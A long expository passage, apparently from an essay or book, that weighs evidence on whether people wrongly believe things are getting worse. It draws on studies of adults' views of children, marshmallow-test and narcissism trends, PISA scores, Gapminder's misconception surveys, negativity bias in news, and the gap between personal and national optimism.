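The content of the complaints has changed too. Protzko and Schooler write that people have made the same complaints about reading and respect for elders for 2,500 years. But in another paper, *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, they quote Plato's Socrates warning that writing would make learners forgetful. Socrates worried that young people would rely on written texts, whereas people today worry that young people don't read enough.

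### Who thinks the young are getting worse

Protzko and Schooler's first three studies asked American adults to compare children today with children when the participants were young.

| Participants | Trait | Average opinion | Who saw the most decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,824 | Respect for elders | Less than before | People with more authoritarian views |
| 134 | Intelligence | No change | People who did better on a vocabulary test |
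| 1,500 | Enjoyment of reading | Less than before | People who recognised more authors' names |

People who scored highest on a trait were the most likely to think that children had declined in it. The effect seems to be specific to each trait. Authoritarian participants were no more likely than others to think that children were becoming less intelligent, and conservatives were no more likely than liberals to think that children enjoyed reading less.

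These associations are modest. A participant's own standing explains roughly 7 percent of the differences in opinion about respect, 5 percent for reading and 3 percent for intelligence. The intelligence result comes from a small sample and only just reached statistical significance. Intelligence is still the clearest case of a mistake, because American children's scores on intelligence tests had been rising for decades. Protzko and Schooler excluded anyone who had heard of this rise, which psychologists call the Flynn effect.

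The result for respect may instead mean that authoritarian participants hold children to a stricter standard. The authoritarianism questionnaire measures how much people value obedience and authority, not how respectful they were as children. But a strict standard alone would make children of every period look bad. To see a decline, these participants must also remember the children of their youth as more obedient, or be right that children have changed.

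### Projecting the present self onto the past

Protzko and Schooler propose two mechanisms. People who are good at something notice when others are bad at it, so a keen reader notices children who don't read. People also know little about what children were like decades ago, so they base their picture of those children on what they themselves are like now. The keen reader assumes that she loved books as a child and that her classmates did too. This differs from mistaking a change in oneself for a change in the world, because here people fail to notice how much they have changed.

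Simple algebra shows what the second mechanism can explain. Let *P* be the true level of a trait among children when a person was young, *N* the level among children today, and *S* the person's own level now. If her present self has weight *w* in her memory of those earlier children, she remembers their level as (1 − *w*)*P* + *wS*. She then reports a change of (*N* − *P*) − *w*(*S* − *P*).

Suppose children's enjoyment of reading has stayed at 4 on a seven-point scale and *w* is 0.3. An adult who rates her own enjoyment at 6 will report a fall of 0.6 points, and an adult at 2 will report a rise of 0.6. Projection can therefore explain why people disagree about the young, but it makes people see a decline on average only if adults typically score higher than the children they are remembering. That is likely for self-control, which grows with age, but less obvious for reading.

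In study 4, Protzko and Schooler asked participants how much they and their childhood friends had enjoyed reading. The more people said they enjoyed reading now, the more they remembered their friends enjoying it. Protzko and Schooler see this as evidence of biased memory, but the memories could also be accurate. Children who love books may well choose friends who love books, and many of them will still enjoy reading as adults.

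Protzko and Schooler reply that people who recognised more authors remembered their friends as less keen on reading, once their own stated enjoyment of reading was held constant. If well-read adults had simply grown up among bookish children, they should have remembered their friends as keener. But stated enjoyment may be a good indicator of what sort of friends someone had, so holding it constant could remove the effect Protzko and Schooler were looking for.

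Study 5 was an experiment meant to settle this by changing what people thought of themselves. Another 1,500 Americans took the test of authors' names, and a computer gave them false results. It told some of them, chosen at random, that they were among the best-read 15 percent of the population, and the rest that they were in the bottom 15 percent. Those who got the bad result said that they enjoyed reading a little less than the others did, and remembered enjoying it a little less as children.

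The other results are much weaker than the theory requires. The theory is about how people remember other children, but the false results did not detectably change how participants remembered their friends. The false results also had no detectable direct effect on how much decline participants saw. Protzko and Schooler found only an indirect effect on participants' opinion of children today, through their memories of their own childhood reading. This effect was about one twenty-fifth the size of the association in study 3.

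The order of the questions weakens the evidence further. Participants gave their opinion of today's children before they described their own childhood, so the opinion they had just given could have influenced their memories. Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that the effects were small and that other mechanisms are probably at work.

The paper says that its studies cannot rule out real declines. Protzko was less cautious in public, saying in UC Santa Barbara's *Kids These Days* that a mental trick makes each new generation appear to be in decline "even though they're not".

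### Bad traits and older critics

*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (Protzko and Schooler, 2022) extended the research to undesirable traits. In one study, 1,500 American adults said that children had become more narcissistic, entitled and manipulative, less able to control themselves and less concerned about right and wrong. As the theory predicts, people who scored low on a bad trait, such as narcissism, were especially likely to say that it was becoming more common among children.

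However, even the most narcissistic participants thought that children had at best stayed the same. If they had projected their own narcissism onto the children of their youth, today's children should have seemed less narcissistic. Protzko and Schooler suggest that people with bad traits think too highly of themselves and project that flattering self-image instead. It is also possible that nearly everyone starts with a general belief in decline, which projection only strengthens or weakens.

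In the other study, 1,264 adults compared children today with the children of their youth on ten traits, and older participants generally judged the change more harshly. On a scale from −3 to 3, 70-year-olds' ratings of the change in children's work ethic averaged about 0.8 points worse than 30-year-olds'. For intelligence, the difference was about 0.2 points and not statistically significant. Protzko and Schooler consider several explanations, including that older people have fonder memories and less contact with children. But the 70-year-olds were also judging change over 40 more years, which may explain the gap, as it did in some of Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies.

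Participants who thought that a trait stays fixed throughout life usually saw the least decline in it between generations. Protzko and Schooler tried to change these beliefs to see whether opinions of children would change too, but the attempt failed, so it is unclear which belief influences the other.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Self-control is one of the few traits for which researchers can compare such complaints with tests of young children. In the marshmallow test, developed by the psychologist Walter Mischel in the 1960s, a child can have one treat immediately or two if she waits for the experimenter to return. John Protzko collected all the results he could find, published and unpublished, from children aged ten or younger. Before analysing them, he asked 260 experts on children's cognitive development what he would find. Just over half predicted that self-restraint had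 declined, 20 percent predicted no change, and 16 percent predicted an improvement (Jarrett, 2017, *Children of today are better at delaying gratification than previous generations*).

The 16 percent of experts who expected children to have improved were right, as waiting times had risen by about a minute per decade over 50 years. Protzko (2020), in *Kids These Days!*, puts the gain at a fifth of a standard deviation per decade, similar to the rise in IQ scores. The paper also reports that 84 percent of the experts expected children to be worse or no different, but this apparently includes those who said there would not be enough data to tell, so it somewhat overstates how many were wrong.

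Protzko found only four studies from the 1970s and none from the 1980s, compared with sixteen from the 2010s. *Cohort Effects in Children's Delay of Gratification* (Carlson, Shoda and colleagues, 2018) made a more careful comparison of 840 American children from similar middle- to high-income families, all aged three to five when tested. In a test lasting up to ten minutes, children in the 2000s waited on average two minutes longer than children in the 1960s and one minute longer than children in the 1980s. The researchers also surveyed 354 adults, who expected children's waiting times to have fallen.

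Carlson and colleagues found improvement about half as fast as Protzko did. Their ten-minute limit may be part of the reason, since a child who could have waited fifteen minutes would count as having waited ten. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both use Mischel's early experiments. But both found improvement, and both groups of forecasters got the direction wrong.

It is less clear what the improvement means outside the laboratory. Science News' *Kids today are waiting longer than ever in the classic marshmallow test* notes that the children in Carlson's study were white and middle class. Mischel, a co-author of the study, cautioned in Medical Xpress (2018) that the results do not show how children cope with everyday temptations. *Delay of gratification and adult outcomes* (Sperber, Vandell and colleagues, 2024) found that the test does not reliably predict how people fare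 as adults. A parent who says that children can't put down a tablet could therefore still be right, but the data do contradict the experts' prediction, which was about this test.

### The narcissism epidemic

Researchers sometimes make the complaint too. In the 2000s, the psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues argued that American students were becoming more narcissistic, an idea that became known as the "narcissism epidemic". *Does a narcissism epidemic exist in modern western societies?* summarises the evidence for it. In 1963, 12 percent of adolescents agreed with the statement "I am an important person", but 77 to 80 percent did in 1992. Books and song lyrics also became more self-centred.

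The dispute has mostly concerned the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire in which people choose between pairs of statements, such as "I see myself as a good leader" and "I am not sure if I would make a good leader". Comparing scores across decades assumes that equally narcissistic people would give the same answers in each decade. That assumption could fail if, for instance, schools began to encourage every pupil to think of herself as a leader. *The Narcissism Epidemic Is Dead; Long Live the Narcissism Epidemic* (Wetzel, Brown and colleagues, 2017) tested it with about 60,000 students from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. The study found a small decline in narcissism after correcting for differences in how the groups answered.

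Twenge and her colleagues later revised their account. Their analysis of scores from 1982 to 2016, *Egos Deflating with the Great Recession*, links a drop in narcissism to the economic crisis that began around 2008. PsyPost's *Study finds narcissism levels dropped in the United States* reports that they also considered social media a possible cause, because young people's happiness and self-esteem fell when it became popular.

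The largest analysis, *A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?* (Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig, 2024), combined 1,105 studies with 546,225 participants. It found no earlier rise that the recession could have reversed. Scores were mostly stable in the 1980s and 1990s and then fell. Researchers still disagree about whether narcissism rose before 2008, but they agree that it has not been rising since.

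*Development of narcissism across the life span* (2024) combined studies that followed the same people over time and found that narcissism typically falls between the ages of 8 and 77. This decline may have made it easier to believe in a narcissism epidemic among the young. A 60-year-old who finds 20-year-olds self-absorbed may be right about them, but to show that their generation is worse, she would have to compare them with her own generation at 20.

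### When the measurements did fall

School performance has recently declined in many countries. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. In its latest round, average reading and mathematics scores across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, were the lowest on record. OECD (2026) reports that between 2015 and 2025 reading scores fell by 28 points, or about a year and a half of learning, and mathematics scores fell by 22 points. Half of the fall in reading came in the last three years.

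Some of the fall may be due to carelessness. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that "hasty reading", in which students read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled to 9 percent between 2018 and 2025, an increase of between four and five percentage points. Even if each of these extra students lost 100 points by rushing, which is about one standard deviation in PISA scores, the average would fall by less than five points, so most of the decline must have other causes.

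The decline is also recent and uneven. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, reading scores peaked around 2012, so the complaint that teenagers were reading worse than before was wrong about the OECD average in 2012 but right in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students from advantaged families and by 4 among disadvantaged students. Türkiye and several other countries scored higher in science in 2025 than in 2015.

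Children also read less for pleasure than they used to. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an American government survey, about 35 percent of 13-year-olds said in 1984 that they read for fun almost every day. The figure was 27 percent in 2012, 17 percent in 2020 and 14 percent in 2023.

This complicates Protzko and Schooler's interpretation of their reading studies. Participants said that children enjoy reading less now than when the participants were young, and many of them were probably right. Well-read people may have been more likely to say so because they pay more attention to books and had noticed a real change. Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that, if some declines are real, their findings would show who perceives them accurately.

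Protzko and Schooler note that the rise in intelligence scores has stalled in some countries and reversed in some Nordic ones, although they believed in 2019 that it was continuing in the United States. The complaint that children are becoming less intelligent could therefore be true in Denmark but false in the United States.

### Do complaints follow the measurements?

Complaints about children's reading would be useful evidence if adults complained more when reading scores fell and less when they rose. Nobody seems to have asked adults the same question about children's reading often enough to find out whether they do. In *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, commented that the latest PISA results were no surprise to anyone paying attention. That comment came after the scores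 were out, so it doesn't show that teachers had noticed the decline. For that, we would need to know whether they were less worried in 2012, when scores were at their peak.

The available polls suggest that complaints can grow without a general decline in what researchers measure. In 1998, the share of Americans who thought young people's sense of right and wrong had weakened was more than twice what it had been in 1952. Over much of that time, intelligence scores rose and young children became more patient in the marshmallow test, though students' empathy fell from 1979 onwards. None of these measures captures a sense of right and wrong, so the poll respondents may have been right. But their answers show that complaints about the young have not been constant, at least in the United States.

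PISA scores could be used to test whether adults' complaints about young people's reading reflect real changes. At each round, pollsters could ask adults in every participating country whether 15-year-olds read better or worse than ten years earlier. If adults were as pessimistic where scores had risen as where they had fallen, their complaints would not be evidence of how scores had changed.

Protzko and Schooler argue that if every generation's complaint had been true, children would have been deteriorating for millennia, which is very unlikely. This is a good reason to think many of the complaints were false, but it does not show which ones. If adults complain equally in every decade while children's reading improves in some and worsens in others, the complaint will be true only in the decades when reading worsens. Someone who hears it in 2026 has to look at the reading scores to find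 out whether it is true.

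## News and mistaken beliefs about world trends

International agencies have measured extreme poverty and child mortality for decades, far more thoroughly than anyone has measured kindness or honesty. Yet most people in rich countries believe that extreme poverty has grown over the past 20 years, when it has fallen by more than half. Because poverty has been measured well, this is a clearer case of illusory decline than the belief that everyday morality is getting worse. The usual explanation for the mistake is that people learn about the world from the news, which is mostly bad.

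### Gapminder's test

The best-known evidence comes from Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that campaigns against misconceptions about the world. In 2017 it commissioned polls of about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries, who were given 12 factual questions with three possible answers each. One question was whether, over the last 20 years, the proportion of the world population living in extreme poverty had almost doubled, stayed more or less the same or almost halved.

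In Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world’s population living*, only 9 percent of respondents said the share of people in extreme poverty had "almost halved", while 60 percent said it had "almost doubled". The share had fallen from 29.5 percent in 1997 to 9.1 percent in 2017. Swedes and Norwegians did best, with 25 percent answering correctly, and Hungarians did worst, with 2 percent.

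Over the whole test, people got an average of 2.2 answers right out of 12. Random guessing would average 4. If some people knew the answer to a question and everyone else guessed blindly, at least a third of the answers would be right, so something must be drawing people towards the wrong answers.

The distribution of scores also shows that participants did worse than chance. About 0.8 percent of random guessers, or (2/3)¹², would get all 12 questions wrong, but 15 percent of participants did. About 37 percent of random guessers would get more than 4 right, compared with only 10 percent of participants.

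Careless participants do not explain the result, because people who click at random get a third of the answers right on average, which raises the overall score. If one in five people had answered the poverty question at random, they would have contributed nearly 7 percentage points to the share of correct answers.

However, systematic errors can have causes other than pessimism. People who are unsure may choose the middle answer because it seems safe, and Gapminder's correct answer was usually at one end of the range. Ipsos MORI's *Mind the Gap* (2017) gives the full results for 12 of the countries, which let us distinguish this habit from pessimism. In every row of the table, the most favourable answer was correct.

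| Question | Most favourable answer | Middle answer | Least favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in extreme poverty over 20 years | 7% | 32% | 61% |
| Change in deaths from natural disasters over 100 years | 9% | 43% | 48% |
| How many of three threatened species have become more endangered | 9% | 27% | 64% |
| Girls in low-income countries who finish primary school | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| One-year-olds with some vaccination | 13% | 44% | 42% |
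| People with some access to electricity | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| World life expectancy | 38% | 44% | 17% |

On the electricity question, as many people chose the most favourable answer as the least favourable, so the low score could come entirely from a preference for the middle answer. On life expectancy, people did better than chance. The first three questions are the only ones in the 12-question test that compare the present with the past, and on all three the most pessimistic answer was the most popular. There is therefore good evidence that people are pessimistic about trends, but whether they are pessimistic about present conditions depends more on the question.

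### Later surveys

Participants in Gapminder's test might have known that poverty had fallen but not that it had halved, which would have left them with no obviously right answer. A survey by Ipsos and the Gates Foundation, also from 2017, avoided this problem by asking only whether the share of people in extreme poverty had increased, decreased or stayed the same. It covered 26,489 people in 28 countries, including some poor ones. Our World in Data's *Most of us are wrong about how the world has changed* (2018), by the economist Max Roser, reports that 52 percent thought the share had increased and about 20 percent knew that it had decreased. More people, 39 percent, knew that fewer children were dying in developing regions.

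People in poorer countries were somewhat more likely to know that extreme poverty was declining. Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* (2017) found that 24 percent of people in developing countries knew this, against 15 percent in developed countries. Another survey, quoted in a forum post titled *Gates 2017 Annual Letter*, found a much larger gap, with 50 percent right in China and 8 percent in Germany and the United States. Germans and Americans had to rely on others to tell them about a decline that Chinese respondents had seen around them.

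People in poorer countries don't always give more accurate answers, though. In 2019, Gapminder repeated its research with 15,500 people in 31 countries (*Global Misconception Study 2019*). The pooled figures in its *Survey Results* show that 12 percent of respondents were right about poverty and 61 percent thought it had almost doubled. In Jordan and Colombia, only 5 percent were right.

### Were the questions fair?

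Gapminder looks for questions that people get wrong, so its scores do not measure how much people know about the world in general. The original test had a thirteenth question, about how climate experts expect temperatures to change over the next century. Gapminder left it out of the scores because 87 percent of people answered correctly that the world would get warmer. Ipsos MORI puts the share of right answers at 17 percent without the climate question and 22 percent with it, so the average is well below a third either way.

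The more important complaint is that the test's right answers were nearly always good news. Christian Berggren, a Swedish professor of industrial management, made a similar criticism in 2018 of *Factfulness*, the book in which the physician Hans Rosling and his co-authors at Gapminder presented the test. He objected that it charted many bad things that were declining and good things that were improving, but left out bad things that were increasing. A test that covered only things that had got worse would make pessimists look better informed than optimists.

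People may get the question about threatened species wrong and still be right about wildlife as a whole. The question was about tigers, giant pandas and black rhinos, none of which had become more critically endangered since 1996. Someone who knew that many other species were in trouble, but knew nothing about these three, would reasonably have guessed wrong.

Berggren's criticism limits what the test can show, but "almost doubled" is still not a reasonable answer about poverty. Gapminder has also found that some mistaken beliefs are too optimistic. For *The Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020), pollsters put 18 questions to 1,036 people in four Nordic countries and to a smaller British sample. The average was 3.2 correct answers, while random guessing would average 6. Coal, oil and gas supplied 81 percent of the world's energy, but most people thought the share was far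 lower and believed the move to clean energy had gone much further than it had.

Gapminder acknowledges that this was not an academic study. The same is true of its 2021 pilot, in which people in Britain, Japan and Brazil answered questions about schooling, vaccination and electricity in 197 countries. Gapminder found that they were roughly right about Western countries but underestimated the rest by 52 percent on average. Careless guesses will produce an underestimate where nearly every child is vaccinated, because people can hardly guess too high. But this cannot fully explain the result, because Western figures are also close to 100 percent and people judged those fairly well. The pilot is still weak evidence about perceived decline, because each question about a country had only about 35 respondents and they were estimating present conditions.

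### The dispute over poverty lines

In a 2019 dispute with Roser and the psychologist Steven Pinker, the anthropologist Jason Hickel challenged the claim that global poverty has fallen. He argued that the World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day was too low for a decent life. He preferred a line of about $7.40 a day, and by that standard the number of poor people had risen since 1981.

The number of poor people can rise while their share of the population falls. If the world's population grows from 6 billion to 7.5 billion and the share below a given poverty line falls from 70 to 60 percent, the number below it rises from 4.2 to 4.5 billion. Hickel thought the number mattered more, since each additional poor person is someone in need. Pinker replied that incomes had risen across the whole distribution, so the trend was the same wherever one drew the line. Our World in Data likewise states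 that the share of people below any poverty line has fallen in recent decades.

Gapminder asked about the proportion of people in extreme poverty, so Hickel's argument does not change the right answer. It does offer an excuse for someone who ignored the word "proportion" and was thinking of everyone who struggles to get by, but that person would still have been wrong to say that poverty had almost doubled.

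The measurements are rough, because the poorest people are mostly subsistence farmers or slum dwellers who leave few records of their income or spending. Gapminder's *Fact Question 3* argues that the direction of the trend is still certain, since the sources of error are probably constant over time. If surveyors missed a fifth of the poor in both 1993 and 2013, for example, both figures would be too low, but the proportional fall would be right. This reasoning would fail if the surveys had changed a great deal, but only enormous errors could turn a rise into a recorded fall from 34 to 10.7 percent.

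In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, using new price data and the higher poverty lines that poor countries had adopted. This lifted its estimate of extreme poverty in 2022 from 9 to 10.5 percent of the world's population. The Bank also recalculated its estimates for earlier years. Anyone who compares an earlier estimate based on the old line with a later one based on the new line can mistake the change of line for a rise in poverty.

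### Where a pessimistic answer would now be right

The answer to Gapminder's question depends heavily on its 20-year time frame. In 2024 the World Bank warned that progress against extreme poverty had slowed almost to a standstill, so someone who was asked about only the last few years could reasonably answer that it had stayed more or less the same.

Child mortality may even have started to rise. In December 2025 the Gates Foundation estimated that deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century, after rich countries cut their spending on global health. This was a model projection, not a count of deaths. If it is right, people who say that more children are dying than a year ago are correct, but those who say so about the last 20 years are still badly wrong, because a rise of about 4 percent undoes little of the earlier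 fall.

Pessimists would also be right about some long trends. Atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen every year since continuous measurement began in 1958. Teenagers in rich countries read worse than they did in 2012, and more people worldwide report worry than in 2006. A fair test of whether people know which way the world is changing would mix questions like these with questions about poverty and vaccination, so that no one could score well just by being optimistic or pessimistic.

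Whether the world is getting better or worse depends on how much weight each trend gets, so unlike the poverty question, it has no right answer. In the 12-country survey by Ipsos MORI, 6 percent of people said the world was getting better and 64 percent said worse. This shows that pessimism is widespread, but not that the pessimists are mistaken.

### Why the news is mostly bad

Gapminder suggests that people imagine the world divided between a few rich people and a vast number of very poor ones, and that news and charity campaigns encourage this picture. That would explain why people overestimate poverty today, but not why they think there was less of it 20 years ago. Bad news can create a false belief in decline only if people picture the past more favourably than the present, either because the bad news of the past has faded from memory, as in the BEAM mechanism, or because they assume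 that things generally get worse.

News is negative partly because of its audience. For *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) showed real news videos to people in 17 countries on six continents. Sensors recorded the participants' heartbeat and skin conductance, which increases when a person sweats slightly from excitement or stress. On average, participants reacted more strongly to negative stories than to positive ones. The researchers argue that a human tendency to pay more attention to bad news is a likelier cause of negative news around the world than the habits of American journalists.

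The University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* notes that the negativity bias in reactions to news was not statistically significant in every country and varied greatly from person to person. The researchers concluded that there is also a large audience for positive news. A stronger bodily reaction to a negative story doesn't show that people would choose it over a positive one.

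People's choices of news are easier to study online. The website Upworthy used to show visitors different headlines for the same story at random and count the clicks. For a story on the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage, it tried one headline about the Supreme Court making millions of people very happy and another about how people would one day be embarrassed that the ban had existed. Because the story was the same, any consistent difference in clicks must have come from how Upworthy presented it.

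*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1 percent. Because these changes are proportional, and only 1.39 percent of viewers clicked on the average headline, one more negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views.

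The effect depended on the kind of negativity. Sad words increased clicks, but frightening words reduced them, to the researchers' surprise, and the result for angry words was inconclusive. Exploratory analyses linked outrage and disapproval to more clicks, so the common idea that news sites profit from fear and outrage may be right about outrage but wrong about fear. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private while sharing is public, so fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that negativity helps an article spread.

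The finding about clicks has held up well. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) disclosed that 22 percent of its experiments might not have properly randomized which headlines visitors saw. The research teams that had used the data repeated their analyses without those experiments, and none of their findings changed materially. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, independently reproduced the results.

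These experiments provide limited evidence about the news because they compared different wordings of the same story, whereas a newspaper's picture of the world depends mainly on which stories it runs. Upworthy's headlines also contained slightly more positive words than negative, even though negative words attracted more clicks. Commercial pressure evidently encourages negativity but does not determine what editors write.

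The speed of events probably matters more. News covers events that happen on a particular day, such as a flood or a massacre, and tends to miss gradual changes such as falling poverty. Roser, in the World Economic Forum's *We don't think the world is getting better*, calculated that newspapers could have run the headline "The number of people in extreme poverty fell by 130,000 since yesterday" every day since 1990. The headline would have reported one of the most important facts about the period, but it would not have been news after the first day.

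The news's focus on sudden changes makes it pessimistic only because sudden changes are more often bad than good. Slow declines go unreported just as slow improvements do, so a person who follows the news closely could be too gloomy about poverty and still miss a gradual loss. The mistake about fossil fuels may have arisen this way. Gapminder suggests that people hear a lot about new clean technologies and assume that these have already replaced much of the coal and oil. The continued burning of coal gets less attention because it is not an event.

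### Does the news cause the pessimism?

None of this proves that following the news makes people believe in decline. Pessimists may prefer bad news, or people may think the world is getting worse for reasons unrelated to the news.

Surveys find that better-informed people are more hopeful. In the 28-country survey, only 17 percent of those who got every question wrong expected the world to be better off in the future, according to Our World in Data, and those with the best scores were the most optimistic. Roser warns that this is only a correlation. The questions were also about progress in development, so the encouraging answer was usually right, and an optimist who knew nothing could have scored well by always choosing it. Some of the apparent link between knowledge and hope may therefore come from hopeful people guessing the encouraging answers.

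Experiments can separate cause from effect, but the available ones mostly measure feelings. In the second study of *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, 229 people watched either a negative or a neutral news video. Scores for bad mood rose from 13.4 to 18.9 in the negative-news group and hardly changed in the neutral-news group. The bad mood did not make people more cautious about risk. In *Staying informed without a cost*, young adults who saw positive news were no happier or calmer under stress than those who saw neutral news.

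These experiments show that people feel worse after watching a news video, not that news leads them to conclude that poverty has doubled. Feeling worse could plausibly contribute to such beliefs, since Prati and Senik found that unhappy people exaggerate how much their own lives have deteriorated. But the experiments were too short to test how years of headlines affect people's views of the world.

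Information can change beliefs about trends. People who chatted with a language model trained on text from before 1930 quickly became less inclined to think that values had declined over the century. The evidence from Sweden is less controlled. When pollsters asked Swedes who had picked a right answer where they had learned it, 46 percent named Hans Rosling or Gapminder, according to his son Ola (Rosling, 2017). Swedes also did unusually well on the poverty question, but Norwegians did equally well.

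Political views do not seem to explain the errors, at least on the divisive subject of refugees. In a study listed in Gapminder's *Misconception Studies*, people who wanted their country to take more refugees were as wrong about the facts as people who wanted it to take fewer. Both groups presumably see many of the same news reports.

Even if people everywhere tend to react more strongly to bad news, that tendency alone can't explain why the Chinese are so much more hopeful than the French. In a YouGov survey of 17 countries, 41 percent of Chinese internet users said that the world was getting better, compared with an average of 10 percent. GlobeScan's *2026 Outlook* also finds widespread optimism in China, Vietnam, Nigeria and Egypt, and much more pessimism in Europe and North America. Chinese news is state-controlled and may be more cheerful, but Chinese people have also become much richer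 within their own lifetimes. We can't tell from opinion surveys how much of their optimism comes from the news and how much from their own experience.

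## Judging one's own life and judging society

People who are gloomy about their country are usually fairly content with their own lives. The writer David Whitman called this difference the optimism gap. In *The Optimism Gap* (1998), he argued that Americans exaggerated national problems and understated problems close to home. The gap alone does not show which of the two judgments is wrong, or whether either is.

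In the 1980s the journalist Nicholas Lemann tracked down people who appeared in photographs from the 1940s. Nearly all said that their own lives had improved since then, but most thought that American life had gotten worse, according to Patheos' *Why We're So Pessimistic* (2011). Both answers can be true, because someone who was a poor young worker in the 1940s could expect to be better off forty years later even if the country had not improved.

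### How wide the gap is

Gallup asks the same people how satisfied they are with their own lives and with the way things are going in the country. In January 2025, 44 percent of Americans were very satisfied and 37 percent somewhat satisfied with their personal lives, according to Gallup's *New Low in U.S. 'Very Satisfied' With Personal Life* (2025). Only 20 percent were satisfied with the way things were going in the country (full results, Gallup 2025). At least 61 percent were therefore satisfied with their own lives but not with the country.

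By January 2026, 34 percent of Americans were satisfied with the country. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government* (2026) reports that 3 percent of Democrats were satisfied with the country, although 80 percent were satisfied with their personal lives. Views of the country seem to have worsened since. In PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), 71 percent of Americans say the country is headed in the wrong direction, up from 62 percent in 2025.

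The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, runs a yearly survey that covers the economy in more detail. The latest reached 13,099 people in October 2025, as Burns (2026) reported for Reuters. The figures below come from the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households (SHED)*.

| Year | Own finances at least okay | Local economy good or excellent | National economy good or excellent | Worse off than a year earlier |
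|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 75% | 63% | 50% | 14% |
| 2020 | 75% | 43% | 26% | 24% |
| 2021 | 78% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| 2022 | 73% | 38% | 18% | 35% |
| 2025 | 73% | 45% | 26% | 28% |

On these figures, the gap between people's own finances and the national economy grew from 25 points in 2019 to 47 in 2025. Its size in any one year depends on how the answers are grouped, because the two questions have different scales. "Doing okay" financially counts as favourable but an "only fair" economy does not, though both answers may mean something middling. In 2025, 34 percent said they were "living comfortably", according to the Federal Reserve's *Overall Financial Well-Being*. Counting only this group as favourable would shrink the gap to 8 points. The growth of the gap is more reliable than its size, because the scales stayed the same.

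The last column suggests that some of the national gloom came from people's own experience. Between 2019 and 2022, the share whose finances were at least okay barely changed, but the share who were worse off than a year earlier rose from 14 to 35 percent, so many people had evidently become worse off but were still doing okay. Personal experience can't explain all of the gloom, though. In 2021, people's own finances were the best in the series and the share who had become worse off was lower than in 2020, yet ratings of the national economy slipped further.

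The gap is also common outside the United States. *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*, by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, describes an Ipsos survey of 30 countries about 2025. In France, 85 percent said it had been a bad year for the country, and 45 percent said it had been a bad year for them and their family. In the Netherlands, the figures were 60 percent and about 30 percent. Singapore was a rare exception. The two questions differ only in whom they concern, so differing scales can't explain the gap.

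People underestimate how happy their compatriots are. About a decade ago, Ipsos MORI asked people in 40 countries how many of their fellow citizens would say that they were rather or very happy. Harford (2026), in *It's the end of the world as we know it*, compares the guesses with what people had told the World Values Survey. In South Korea, 90 percent had called themselves happy, but the average guess was 24 percent. Canadians and Norwegians made the highest guesses, at 60 percent, which was still below the 69 percent who called themselves happy in Hungary, the least happy country. Some people may exaggerate their happiness to an interviewer, but that doesn't explain the gap, because participants were asked to guess what others would say.

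### People one knows and people in general

Study 5a by Mastroianni and Gilbert found a similar gap in judgments about morality. Participants compared people in general in 2005 and 2020. They also rated the kindness of the people in their "personal worlds", meaning everyone they dealt with in daily life, such as relatives, colleagues and neighbours. The table shows the average change they reported.

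| Comparison between 2005 and 2020 | People in general | People in one's personal world |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.36 | not measured |
| The same individuals at both dates | −0.15 | +0.23 |
| Younger newcomers, compared with older people who had gone | −0.44 | −0.23 |

The contrast is clearest in the middle row. Participants said that people in general had become slightly less kind over the 15 years, but that the people they had known throughout had become kinder. Nearly everyone is known personally by someone. If the participants' acquaintances were typical, the two figures describe the same population and can't both be right.

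The participants' acquaintances may not have been typical, however. People tend to lose touch with friends who treat them badly, so the friends they still have after 15 years are disproportionately those who turned out well. That could explain some of the improvement even if participants judged every acquaintance accurately.

The exception is that participants rated the younger people who had entered their lives since 2005 as less kind than the older people who had left. This difference was about half as large as the one they saw among people in general. Mastroianni and Gilbert count this as support for their explanation, BEAM, because they had predicted that the illusion would shrink, disappear or reverse among people whom participants knew well, but a prediction that allows all three outcomes is easy to satisfy.

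The result fits a simple version of BEAM poorly. People hear mostly good things about those they know, and good impressions fade too. Good impressions of a colleague who left in 2008 have had longer to fade than those of one who arrived in 2018, so the newcomer should seem kinder. Participants said the opposite. Age might explain this, as it might explain the ratings of replacement in study 3. Many participants were presumably comparing young colleagues with grandparents or retired neighbours, who may have been kinder because they were older. Only 145 of the 283 participants contributed to this comparison, so the figure is less precise than the others.

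### What might cause the gap

Researchers and journalists have proposed several explanations, which differ on where the error lies.

| Explanation | Judgment most likely to be wrong | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| People know more about their own lives | Society | Judgments get less accurate with distance, and statistics correct them |
| People flatter themselves | One's own life | Personal expectations turn out too rosy when compared with what happens |
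| News about strangers is mostly bad | Society | The gap is widest on heavily reported subjects and smaller among people who avoid the news |
| People judge the country by who governs it | Society | The gap nearly vanishes among supporters of the governing party |

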